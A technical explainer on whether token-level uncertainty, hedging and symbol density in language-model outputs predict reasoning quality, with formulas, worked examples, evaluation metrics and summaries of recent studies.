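# Token-level uncertainty, hedging and symbolic derivation as signs of reasoning quality in language models

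## What are the signals, and what would count as good reasoning?

Token-level uncertainty, hedging and symbolic derivation are features of a language model's output that people and programs use to judge its reasoning without checking it. Some of these features are in the text itself, such as how often "probably" occurs or how much of a page is algebra. Others are in the probabilities from which the model generated the text. These features are appealing mostly because they are easy to measure. The model already computes the probabilities as it generates text, and counting words takes very little computation. Checking a long solution requires an expert or a reliable grading program, and often there is no reference answer to compare it with.

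The intuition behind these signals comes from people. A student who hesitates is more likely to be wrong, and one who writes clear algebra probably knows the subject. Whether anything similar holds for language models is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as good reasoning.

### From probabilities to text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. More precisely, the model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, while words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens.

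For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(v) = exp(u(v)) / Σ exp(u(w)), where u(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities are the next-token distribution at that position.

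A program then has to pick one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable, here "all". Random sampling draws in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about one time in three. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the context, the network computes a new distribution, and this repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end. Most systems sample with a temperature, a number τ that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

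Because sampling is random, a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Sampling agreement, or self-consistency, is the share of these answers that match. Measuring it doesn't require access to probabilities, but it takes several solutions per question, while the other signals need only one.

### Log-probability, perplexity and entropy

The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model writes "all" and then "the", which has probability 0.77 once "all" is in place, the two log-probabilities are −0.82 and −0.26 (natural logarithms). Adding them gives the log-probability of the whole text:

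log P(w₁ … wₙ) = Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

This total always falls as a text gets longer. A solution of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a total probability below 0.7 percent, although nothing in it was hard to predict. Comparisons between solutions therefore usually divide by length. Perplexity does this:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

The perplexity of "all the" is 1.72, roughly as if the model had chosen evenly among 1.72 options at each position. Low perplexity means predictable text. Jurafsky and Martin caution that the value depends on how the text splits into tokens, so perplexities from models with different tokenizers are hard to compare.

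Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is at one position, whichever token the program goes on to pick:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. Natural logarithms give it in nats and base-2 logarithms in bits. The four-word distribution has an entropy of 1.21 nats, or 1.75 bits, and the maximum for four options is 2 bits. If the sampler draws "that", the log-probability drops to −2.53, but the entropy is still 1.21 nats because the distribution has not changed.

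Entropy and log-probability are the most common measures of token-level uncertainty. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) computes five scores at each position, and the toy distribution is enough to show how each behaves.

| Score | Definition | At temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −Σ p log p | 1.21 nats | 0.94 nats |
| Negative log-probability of the top token | −log p₁ | 0.82 | 0.53 |
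| Margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Nucleus size | fewest tokens whose probabilities reach 0.9 | 3 | 2 |
| Near-tie share | share of tokens with at least 0.9 × p₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last two columns have the same logits, but four of the five scores differ between them, so a threshold tuned at one temperature may not suit another. Each score also describes a single position, so combining hundreds of them into one number for a solution requires further choices.

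Access to token probabilities also varies between models. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, could obtain only the 20 most probable tokens at each position from OpenAI and DeepSeek. They treated the remaining probability as one extra token, which slightly underestimates the entropy. For models they ran themselves, Thoria and colleagues retrieved the top 200 tokens, which hold about 99 percent of the probability. They left out Claude models because these exposed no log-probabilities.

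A token's probability is the chance that the model writes that token in that place, not the chance that the resulting statement is true. Toney-Wails and Wails prompted GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin. Both models answered "heads" every time, with a probability that rounds to 1. "Heads" was an acceptable reply, but its token probability did not reflect the odds of a coin flip. GPT-4.1's entropy was 0.0002 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

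### Traces, hedges and density

Most of the text in question is the reasoning trace, or "chain of thought", which a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is one trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace first. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) keeps the word "reasoning" in quotation marks throughout, partly because this training rewards a correct answer and not a valid trace. It also cites evidence that training on traces whose content makes no sense can still improve a model's answers. A trace may therefore look like an argument even when its steps don't support the answer.

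A hedge is a word or phrase that expresses doubt, such as "might" or "I think". Hedging is usually measured as a rate, such as the number of hedge markers per 1,000 characters of trace in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026). Someone has to choose the list of markers, and counting them doesn't distinguish doubt about the current step from a polite habit. Connectives, which link or redirect steps ("so", "thus", "wait", "alternatively"), can be measured similarly. *Oops, Wait* (2026) compares such words in correct and incorrect traces.

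How often a model hedges also depends on what its training rewarded. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than admitting doubt. They argue that tuning models for such tests favours confident guesses. Their argument is about answers and may not apply to the middle of a trace, where expressing doubt doesn't lower the score. But it is a reason not to take an unhedged answer as a sign of knowledge.

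Information density comes from the study of human language, where researchers commonly measure it by surprisal, the number of bits a word conveys in its context, as *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) explains. Surprisal is just negative log-probability. For a reasoning step s, Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *The Density of Thought*, take the mean over its tokens:

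density(s) = (1/|s|) Σ −log p(t | prompt and earlier text), summed over the |s| tokens t of the step.

This is the logarithm of the step's perplexity, so "dense" and "improbable" describe the same measurement, although "dense" sounds more favorable. Much of the interest is in how this value varies across steps. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, speakers who have a choice prefer to spread information evenly. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) examines whether good reasoning traces also spread information evenly, and treats sharp spikes as possible signs of confusion or error.

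In ordinary speech, "dense" means something closer to "terse". To measure density in this sense, Kalhan and colleagues use a rule-based program to remove articles, auxiliary verbs and other predictable grammatical words, then record the share of tokens removed. A low share means the text is dense. The calculation doesn't use model probabilities.

Symbol density is the share of a text made up of mathematical symbols. The line "40² + 40 + 41 = 41²" is almost entirely symbols. Written as "forty squared plus forty plus forty-one is forty-one squared", it has the same content but a symbol density of zero. Symbol density therefore measures notation. Counting characters cannot establish that a text contains a symbolic derivation, which is a chain of formulas in which each follows from what came before.

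### Three targets

To ask whether a signal marks bad reasoning, one needs a label for bad reasoning, and at least three are in use.

The easiest standard to apply is final-answer correctness, which means that the last answer matches the reference, whatever came before it. A short program can check this by extracting the answer from a marked box. Thoria and colleagues define failure this way, and Grünefeld and colleagues train their classifiers to predict whether the final answer is right. Most of the evidence on these signals is based on labels of this kind.

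A step is valid if it follows from the premises and the steps before it. Fewer experiments use step validity, because every step must be judged. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses it to compare the entropy of valid and invalid segments within traces.

A rigorous derivation is even more demanding, because its steps must all be valid and it must leave no gap that a competent reader would reject. Judgments of rigor therefore depend on the reader, perhaps more than they should. When *Gemini* acted as judge in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), it tended to mark a proof incomplete for relying on an unfamiliar theorem, even when the theorem was applied correctly and human graders disagreed with the mark.

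These labels can give very different results. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Grok 3 mini found the right final answer on 71.5 percent of its problems, but only 6.0 percent of its solutions also had sound steps. For o1 the figures were 62.5 and 8.0 percent. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy but differed significantly in how often they also gave a valid proof. The size of the gap is specific to these 2025 models. More generally, a signal that predicts right answers may or may not predict sound proofs, and only an experiment with the stricter label can show whether it does.

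Few experiments use the stricter label, in large part because it is expensive. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes an early plan to build a benchmark from proof problems. Frontier models judged proofs well but cost too much at that scale, and the cheaper judges were either inaccurate or biased towards particular models. The benchmark therefore uses problems with final answers, with a separate check on the proofs.

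### An example with prime numbers

One example is the claim that n² + n + 41, an expression that goes back to Euler, is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The claim is false, but someone testing values of n in order would have to try many before finding a counterexample.

Suppose a fluent solution goes through the cases from n = 0, which gives 41, and n = 1, which gives 43, up to n = 39, which gives 1601. It correctly identifies all forty values as prime, then concludes "therefore always". The last step is invalid because forty cases do not prove the claim for infinitely many, and the answer is wrong.

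Now imagine a hedged one: "I think it may fail. At n = 40, 40² + 40 + 41 = 41², which is not prime." The arithmetic is easy to confirm, because 40² + 40 is 40 × 41, and one more 41 makes 41 × 41. A single counterexample refutes a claim about every n, so this is a complete disproof. The doubtful opening takes nothing away from it. (There are infinitely many other failures. *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited* notes that the value at any positive multiple of 41 is composite, as every term then contains a factor of 41.)

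Two more short answers help separate the targets. One is "No, because the value is never prime when n is even". Its conclusion is correct, but its reason is false, since n = 2 gives 47, which is prime. The other is "No, because n = 40 gives 1681, which is not prime". This is true, but it doesn't show the factorisation.

| Solution | Final answer | Steps | Rigorous derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty checks, "therefore always" | wrong | last one invalid | no |
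| "I think it may fail", 41² | right | valid | yes |
| "Never prime when n is even" | right | invalid | no |
| "1681, which is not prime" | right | valid | depends on the reader |

In this example, the surface signals favor the wrong solution. The fluent solution has no hedges, and its tokens would probably be easy to predict because each line repeats the pattern of the one before. The hedged solution has two hedges in 72 characters, or about 28 per 1,000 characters, though such rates are unstable in short texts. An invented example cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that neither confidence nor doubt is part of what makes a derivation valid. Any link between them and validity therefore has to come from how models behave in practice.

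### Ranking solutions and trusting the numbers

The standard measure of how well a signal separates wrong solutions from right ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. One can compute it by counting pairs, without drawing the curve. For example, a suspicion score might give three wrong solutions 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four right ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. These form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of a wrong and a right solution. The wrong solution at 0.9 scores higher than all four right ones, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. That makes 9 correctly ordered pairs out of 12, an AUROC of 0.75. A tie counts as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the signal works if one reverses its ranking.

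AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all seven scores by ten leaves it at 0.75, though a solution that is certainly wrong then has a score of 0.09. Calibration measures how closely the scores themselves match the observed rate of being right. With good calibration, about 80 percent of the solutions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking either. A program that gave each of the seven solutions a 3/7 chance of being wrong would match the overall error rate exactly and have an AUROC of 0.5. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues note that a model with no knowledge of the language can bring their measure of miscalibration to zero by spreading its probability evenly over all strings. A user needs good ranking to choose the better of two solutions and good calibration to decide whether to act on a single one.

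### Why the error rate matters

AUROC also doesn't reflect how common errors are. If the example had ten copies of each right solution, making 3 wrong and 40 right, AUROC would still be 0.75, because every wrong solution would outrank the same share of right ones. But a person working down the list from the most suspect solution would have to check many more right solutions to find all the wrong ones.

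Precision and recall capture this. Precision is the share of flagged solutions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that are flagged. PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall. One common method of computing it averages the precision at each wrong solution in the list. In the original seven, these precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, which average 0.76. With the right solutions copied tenfold, they are 1/1, 2/12 and 3/23, which average 0.43.

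The PR-AUC expected from guessing also changes. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives it as the share of positives in the data, which here is the share of wrong solutions. That is 3/7, or 0.43, for the original list and 3/43, or 0.07, for the longer one. A PR-AUC of 0.43 is therefore no better than guessing on the first list but far better on the second. Failure rates in the experiments of Thoria and colleagues ranged from 5 to 84 percent, so a PR-AUC reported without the failure rate would mean very little.

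Researchers disagree about whether PR-AUC or AUROC is the better measure. Thoria and colleagues prefer PR-AUC because AUROC can stay high while precision on a rare class is poor. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that rare classes call for PR-AUC. They prove that correcting a misordered pair of neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is, but raises PR-AUC more when the pair is near the top. They argue that the choice should depend on the use. PR-AUC suits a reviewer who has time to check only the most suspect solutions, and AUROC suits a comparison of signals with no particular use in mind.

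The precision of a single warning sign, meaning the share of flagged cases that are positive, depends on how common positives are. Saito and Rehmsmeier give the example of a detector that flags 60 percent of positives and 40 percent of negatives. Its precision is 0.6 when half the cases are positive and 0.33 when a quarter are. Suppose the same detector were used to flag wrong solutions at the lowest and highest failure rates that Thoria and colleagues found. About 7 percent of flagged solutions would be wrong at the 5 percent failure rate, and about 89 percent at the 84 percent rate. In both cases a flag multiplies the odds of an error by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so nearly all of the difference comes from how hard the problems were for the model.

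## How are token probabilities turned into a score for a solution?

A solution of 3,000 tokens has 3,000 next-token distributions, one for each position. To rank solutions, a program has to reduce each solution's distributions to one number. This requires choosing what to compute at each position and how to combine the results. In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens in the solution, qᵢ is the probability of the token the model wrote at position i, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens at one position, from highest to lowest. Logarithms are natural.

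### Averages and minima

The simplest score is the mean log-probability of the written tokens:

mean log-probability = (1/n) Σ log qᵢ

The exponential of the average token log-probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and perplexity is the reciprocal of this mean, so all three rank solutions identically. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean as one of several scores for predicting whether generated code works.

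An average can hide a single improbable token. One token at 0.10 among 999 at 0.99 lowers the geometric mean only from 0.990 to 0.988. The minimum token probability, min qᵢ, drops to 0.10 in the same case. It is used because one low-confidence token may be enough to make a text unreliable, but it penalises long solutions. If each token independently had a 1 percent chance of falling below 0.10, 99 percent of 500-token solutions would contain at least one such token and so look unreliable.

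These scores ignore the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. Mean entropy takes them into account:

mean entropy = (1/n) Σ Hᵢ, where Hᵢ is the entropy at position i.

When only the K highest probabilities are available, Bouchard and colleagues rescale them to add up to one before computing entropy, while Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, leave them as they are. The four-word distribution in the previous section has an entropy of 1.21 nats, but K = 2 gives 0.68 nats with rescaling and 0.73 without. Entropies from different papers may therefore not be comparable. Bouchard and colleagues also score a solution by its most uncertain position instead of the mean over all positions, and this was the best of their five token-probability scores in 12 of 15 pairings of model and benchmark.

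The mean margin averages the difference between the top two tokens:

mean margin = (1/n) Σ (p₁ − p₂)

The margin between the two most likely tokens is small when they have similar probabilities, and it leaves out all lower-ranked tokens. Zhou and colleagues use a related score, the logit gap, which is the log-probability of the top token minus that of a lower-ranked one (the twentieth in their main comparison). The softmax denominator cancels, so the gap equals the difference between the two tokens' logits.

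### Self-certainty

Self-certainty measures how far a distribution is from uniform, the case in which every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of V tokens, its value at one position is

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ log( V × p(v) )

and the score for a solution is the mean over positions. The formula is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, with the uniform distribution as the first argument. The order matters. With the arguments swapped, the divergence is log V − H, which ranks distributions exactly as entropy does. Self-certainty is zero for a uniform distribution. For the four-word example it is 0.20 at temperature 1 and 0.69 at temperature 0.5.

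In practice most programs use only the k most probable tokens and drop the constant log V. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, call the result token confidence:

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ, summed over the top k tokens at position i.

High values of C mean high confidence because −log p is large for improbable tokens. When one token has nearly all the probability, the other k − 1 have almost none, and their large values dominate the average. The score therefore depends heavily on how improbable the alternatives are. For example, with k = 3 and a top token at 0.90, C is 2.03 if the two alternatives have 0.05 each. If they have 0.0999 and 0.0001, C is 3.87, although the entropy only falls from 0.39 to 0.33 nats.

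### A worked example

Suppose a solution has ten tokens, nine with probability 0.99 and one with 0.10. The geometric mean is about 0.79, the same as for ten tokens at 0.79 each. To compute the other scores, one also needs to know what else the model could have written. The table has three cases:

- In "slip", the model gave 0.90 to a different token at the weak position, and the sampler happened to draw the 0.10 token.
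- In "tie", ten tokens had 0.10 each at that position.
- In "steady", all ten written tokens had 0.79.

At every other position, one alternative has all the remaining probability.

| Score | Slip | Tie | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean probability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Minimum probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Mean entropy (nats) | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Highest entropy (nats) | 0.33 | 2.30 | 0.51 |
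| Mean margin | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Mean token confidence, k = 2 | 2.20 | 2.31 | 0.90 |

Ranking by geometric mean cannot separate the three solutions. Minimum probability flags the slip and the tie equally. Mean entropy and mean margin both rate the steady solution as the most suspect, because it is moderately uncertain throughout, and the slip as the safest. A slip barely raises entropy, since the distribution was concentrated and sampling happened to draw an unlikely token. The maximum entropy at any single token identifies the tie.

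The last row shows a side effect of truncation. The tie has the highest confidence of the three because its top two tokens have a probability of only 0.10 each, and the formula gives a higher score when the top k probabilities are lower. Over the whole vocabulary, a flat distribution always has the lowest score. With k = 20, a common choice, the distribution would have to be much flatter for truncation to have this effect.

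None of these numbers shows whether a low-probability token is a mistake. It could be a wrong digit, or "hence" where the model usually writes "so". In all five models that Zhou and colleagues tested, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher mean certainty than ordinary words, so a solution can get a higher average just by containing more of them.

### Windows over a long trace

Reasoning traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and Fu and colleagues argue that averaging over so many tokens can hide a breakdown at one step. The average also requires a finished trace, so a program cannot use it to stop a bad trace early. Fu and colleagues propose four scores based on token confidence.

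Group confidence is the mean of Cᵢ over a sliding window, typically the latest 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and neighbouring windows overlap. It is meant to be smoother than single-token values while still reflecting individual stretches of reasoning.

Bottom-10% group confidence is the mean of the lowest 10 percent of these window values. Fu and colleagues observed that stretches of very low confidence, with repeated tokens such as "wait", "however" and "think again", tended to come before errors. They chose 10 percent because it worked well across their models and datasets.

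Lowest group confidence scores a solution by its least confident window alone. It suits early stopping, since a program can compare each new window with a threshold while the model is still writing.

Tail confidence is the mean confidence over a fixed number of final tokens, for example 2,048. The reason given is that long traces often get worse towards the end, and the last steps determine the answer.

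If a trace of 20,000 tokens has a confidence of 15 throughout, except for 2,048 tokens in the middle where it is 8, the average for the whole trace is 14.3, which looks normal. Lowest group confidence is 8 and bottom-10% confidence is a little under 10, but tail confidence is still 15. If the low-confidence stretch came at the end, tail confidence would also be 8. Lowering a single token's confidence by 10 lowers the average of a 2,048-token window by only 0.005, so these scores detect sustained low confidence rather than isolated improbable tokens.

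Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces for each of 30 competition problems to compare the scores. Bottom-10% and tail confidence separated traces with right final answers from those with wrong ones better than the overall mean did. They did not label individual steps, and this association with final-answer correctness doesn't establish their further claim that a drop in confidence disrupts the reasoning and leads to later errors.

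### TokUR: changing the weights slightly

All the scores so far come from one set of distributions. High entropy in such a distribution can mean either that the model doesn't know what comes next or that several continuations are equally good. In *TokUR*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a request to name a city in the UK, where uncertainty would remain high even with unlimited training data because there are many right answers. They call this aleatoric uncertainty, or uncertainty in the data. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's own parameters, which more data could in principle reduce.

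TokUR (token-level uncertainty estimation for reasoning) tries to separate the two by measuring how much the distributions change when the weights change slightly.

1. The unmodified model writes a solution in the usual way.
2. For the query and key matrices in every attention layer, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones, the program adds random noise: W = W₀ + U′εᵀ. Here W₀ is the original matrix, U′ holds its first eight left singular vectors, and ε is a matrix of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. Because U′ has only eight columns, the change has low rank and is cheap to compute.
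3. The program draws this noise twice for each estimate, which gives two slightly different models and so two next-token distributions at each position of the same solution.
4. It computes the entropy of the average distribution, called total uncertainty, and the average of the two entropies, which is the aleatoric part. The difference between them is the epistemic part.
5. It adds up each quantity over all tokens of the solution.

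Suppose one altered model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average distribution is 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each model's own distribution has an entropy of 0.33, so the epistemic part is 0.37. If both models had given 0.5 and 0.5, the total would still be 0.69, but all of it would be aleatoric.

The quality of the split depends on the noise used to alter the weights. A full Bayesian analysis would draw the altered weights from those that are plausible given the training data. Random noise is a substitute that takes less computation, and the researcher chooses its strength. Zhang and colleagues found that uncertainty rose sharply above a strength of about 0.2, and that too much noise worsened the ranking of solutions.

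The TokUR experiments tested how well each score predicted whether the final answer was correct, using small Llama and Qwen models from 2024 (1 to 8 billion parameters) that were not reasoning models. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, TokUR's epistemic score for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for self-certainty and 0.55 for mean log-probability. On the easier GSM8K problems, average token confidence did slightly better than TokUR with the same model, reaching 0.83 against 0.81 for the best TokUR score.

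Much of the advantage on MATH500 seems to come from the fifth step, however. TokUR sums over tokens, while the other scores are averages, and a sum grows with length. Zhang and colleagues checked this by computing each score both ways and by adding a baseline that simply prefers shorter solutions. The AUROC values for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500 were:

| Score | Summed over tokens | Averaged over tokens |
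|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| TokUR, total | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| TokUR, epistemic | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Self-certainty | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Token confidence | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Length alone, shorter is better | 0.76 | – |

Length alone does nearly as well as TokUR on this test, and summed log-probability, which needs no noise, is within two points of TokUR. Wrong solutions from these models were usually longer, which accounts for most of what TokUR detects here. Summed self-certainty scores 0.24 because longer texts get higher totals, and reversing its ranking gives 0.76, the same as length alone. Once length is averaged out, the epistemic score still beats mean log-probability by about six points, so the noise adds some information, but self-certainty does better than both.

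Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts also made little difference, since the total, aleatoric and epistemic scores were usually within a few points of each other. For the Qwen models, the aleatoric score was generally the best. Outside mathematics, TokUR scored 0.71 on zebra puzzles, a type of logic puzzle, while self-certainty was below chance at 0.48. On a programming benchmark, TokUR only matched token confidence, at about 0.63. The length comparison covered only the mathematics sets, so how much length contributed to the puzzle result is unknown.

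As theoretical support, Zhang and colleagues also prove that the summed score, averaged over many sampled solutions, equals the model's uncertainty about the question. The score for one solution is therefore partly a noisy measurement of that uncertainty, whichever solution the model wrote.

### Scores that need repeated generation

To compute sampling agreement, a program generates N solutions to the same question at a temperature above zero, extracts the final answers and counts them:

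agreement = (count of the most common answer) / N

If six of ten solutions give 12, three give 15 and one gives 20, majority voting returns 12 with an agreement of 0.6. To score a single solution, the program can instead use the share of the other solutions that have the same answer.

Agreement ignores how the remaining answers are spread. Entropy over the groups of answers takes this into account:

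H = −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of solutions in group C.

The entropy is 0.90 nats for the split of six, three and one. If the four solutions outside the majority each gave a different answer, the entropy would be 1.23 nats, but agreement would still be 0.6.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, applies this formula to groups of answers with the same meaning, so that "0.5" and "one half" don't count as a disagreement. A short program can convert numerical answers to a standard form. To group sentences, researchers typically use a natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Some versions weight the answers by their probabilities instead of counting them equally.

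The result depends on how the solutions are grouped. When Bouchard and colleagues used an inference model to group generated code, it put all solutions in a single group for more than 80 percent of the Python and SQL problems. The entropy for those problems was zero whether the code worked or not, and AUROC was near 0.5 for most models. They replaced the inference model with a language model that judges whether two programs give the same output for every valid input. The resulting "functional entropy" reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 on Python.

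When solutions are grouped by final answer, neither measure depends on how a particular solution reached its answer, so a sound derivation and a lucky guess get the same score if their answers match. Single-trace scores can differ between the two, but they don't show whether the steps are correct either.

### Cost and access

Token-probability scores require almost no computation beyond writing the solution. TokUR also has to run the altered models, which Zhang and colleagues list as an obstacle to real-time use. Generating more solutions repeats the step that takes the most computation. For GPT-4o on Python problems, Bouchard and colleagues paid about $0.004 for one solution and $0.036 for ten more. Judging which programs were equivalent added between $0.002 and $0.010, for 10 to 55 comparisons. Five extra solutions gave most of the benefit. Long traces require much more computation. Fu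 and colleagues report that majority voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 68 to 82 percent on a set of competition problems, but needed 511 additional traces per question and 100 million additional tokens.

| Score | Solutions needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or minimum log-probability | 1 | log-probability of each written token |
| Margin | 1 | top 2 probabilities |
| Approximate entropy, token confidence | 1 | top k probabilities, often 20 |
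| Exact entropy or self-certainty | 1 | the whole distribution |
| TokUR | 1, plus passes with altered weights | the model's weights |
| Sampling agreement, functional entropy | several | text only |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model has all of this access. Commercial interfaces expose much less. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists up to 20 log-probabilities per position for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none for any Claude model. Newer models generally offer less than this, although research papers still usually describe the older level of access. Google withdrew log-probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025. OpenAI offered none for o1 or GPT-5, and at most five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, depending on the configuration. Hsiao's list ends in March 2026, so later models may differ. Access can also depend on the service. *Fact-Checking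 with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that the native Gemini interface returned no log-probabilities while Google's Vertex AI platform did.

OpenAI's models appear to provide log-probabilities only when reasoning is turned off. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained them only after setting the reasoning effort to "none", and lost them when requesting output in a fixed format. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that says reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. These are users' reports, but they are consistent with Hsiao's list, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page also notes that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter.

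The restriction therefore affects the text that matters most here, the long traces of reasoning models. Researchers can compute token-level scores for these traces from open-weight models, but for many leading closed models they have to rely on repeated sampling or on the wording of whatever text the interface returns.

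## Do wrong solutions show more token-level uncertainty?

In most experiments, solutions that end in a wrong answer have higher token-level uncertainty on average than solutions that end in a right one. But the difference is often too small to identify individual errors reliably, it disappears for some combinations of model and benchmark, and it may arise partly because wrong solutions tend to be longer. Nearly all of this evidence concerns final-answer correctness, though one experiment covers individual steps.

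### Entropy where a mistake begins

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on problems from AMC and AIME, two American mathematics competitions. The researchers split each trace into segments at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro labels each segment valid or invalid, and people check the labels. A segment is invalid if it introduces an error that prevents a correct final answer, so errors that the model later corrects don't count.

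The uncertainty of a segment is the mean entropy of its tokens. Valid segments cluster at low values, while invalid ones have a higher mean and a long tail. Entropy also spikes where an invalid segment follows a valid one. The paper shows these results as plots and gives a p-value below 0.001 for the difference in means. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but with enough segments, two heavily overlapping distributions would produce the same p-value. The paper doesn't give an AUROC, which would show how well entropy identifies an invalid segment.

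More than 85 percent of these transitions fall in the first 30 percent of the trace, partly because wrong traces continue for a long time after the mistake. An error at segment 20 is halfway through a trace of 40 segments but only a quarter of the way through a trace of 80.

In 43.5 percent of the traces, exactly one segment was invalid, so most of the text after the mistake was probably sound reasoning from a false premise, which the labels count as valid. If that text has low entropy like other valid text, most segments in a wrong trace have low entropy, and averaging over the whole trace dilutes the spike at the mistake.

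The researchers also sampled new continuations from the last valid segment of each failed trace. For more than 20 percent of the failures, at least one continuation reached the right answer. In those cases, the model gave some probability to a better path at the point where it went wrong, which is consistent with high entropy there.

### Predicting the answer from the uncertainty curve

Grünefeld and colleagues treat uncertainty as a curve over the trace and try to predict the final answer's correctness from its shape. They compute three measures at every position:

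- the entropy of the distribution
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model wrote
- an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, based on how strongly p would respond to small changes in the model's parameters

The researchers compute each of the three measures for the next token and for the final answer, given the text so far, which produces six curves. They summarise each curve with five numbers: its means over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a fitted straight line, and r², which measures how closely the curve follows that line. A classifier trained on these 30 features predicts whether the answer is right. They train a separate classifier for each model and benchmark and test it on held-out solutions.

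The benchmarks are GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and ProntoQA, a set of short logic puzzles. The table gives AUROC for logistic regression with all 30 features, for logistic regression with only the five features of the next-token entropy curve, and for self-certainty.

| Model | GSM8K: all | GSM8K: entropy | GSM8K: self-certainty | ProntoQA: all | ProntoQA: entropy | ProntoQA: self-certainty |
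|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

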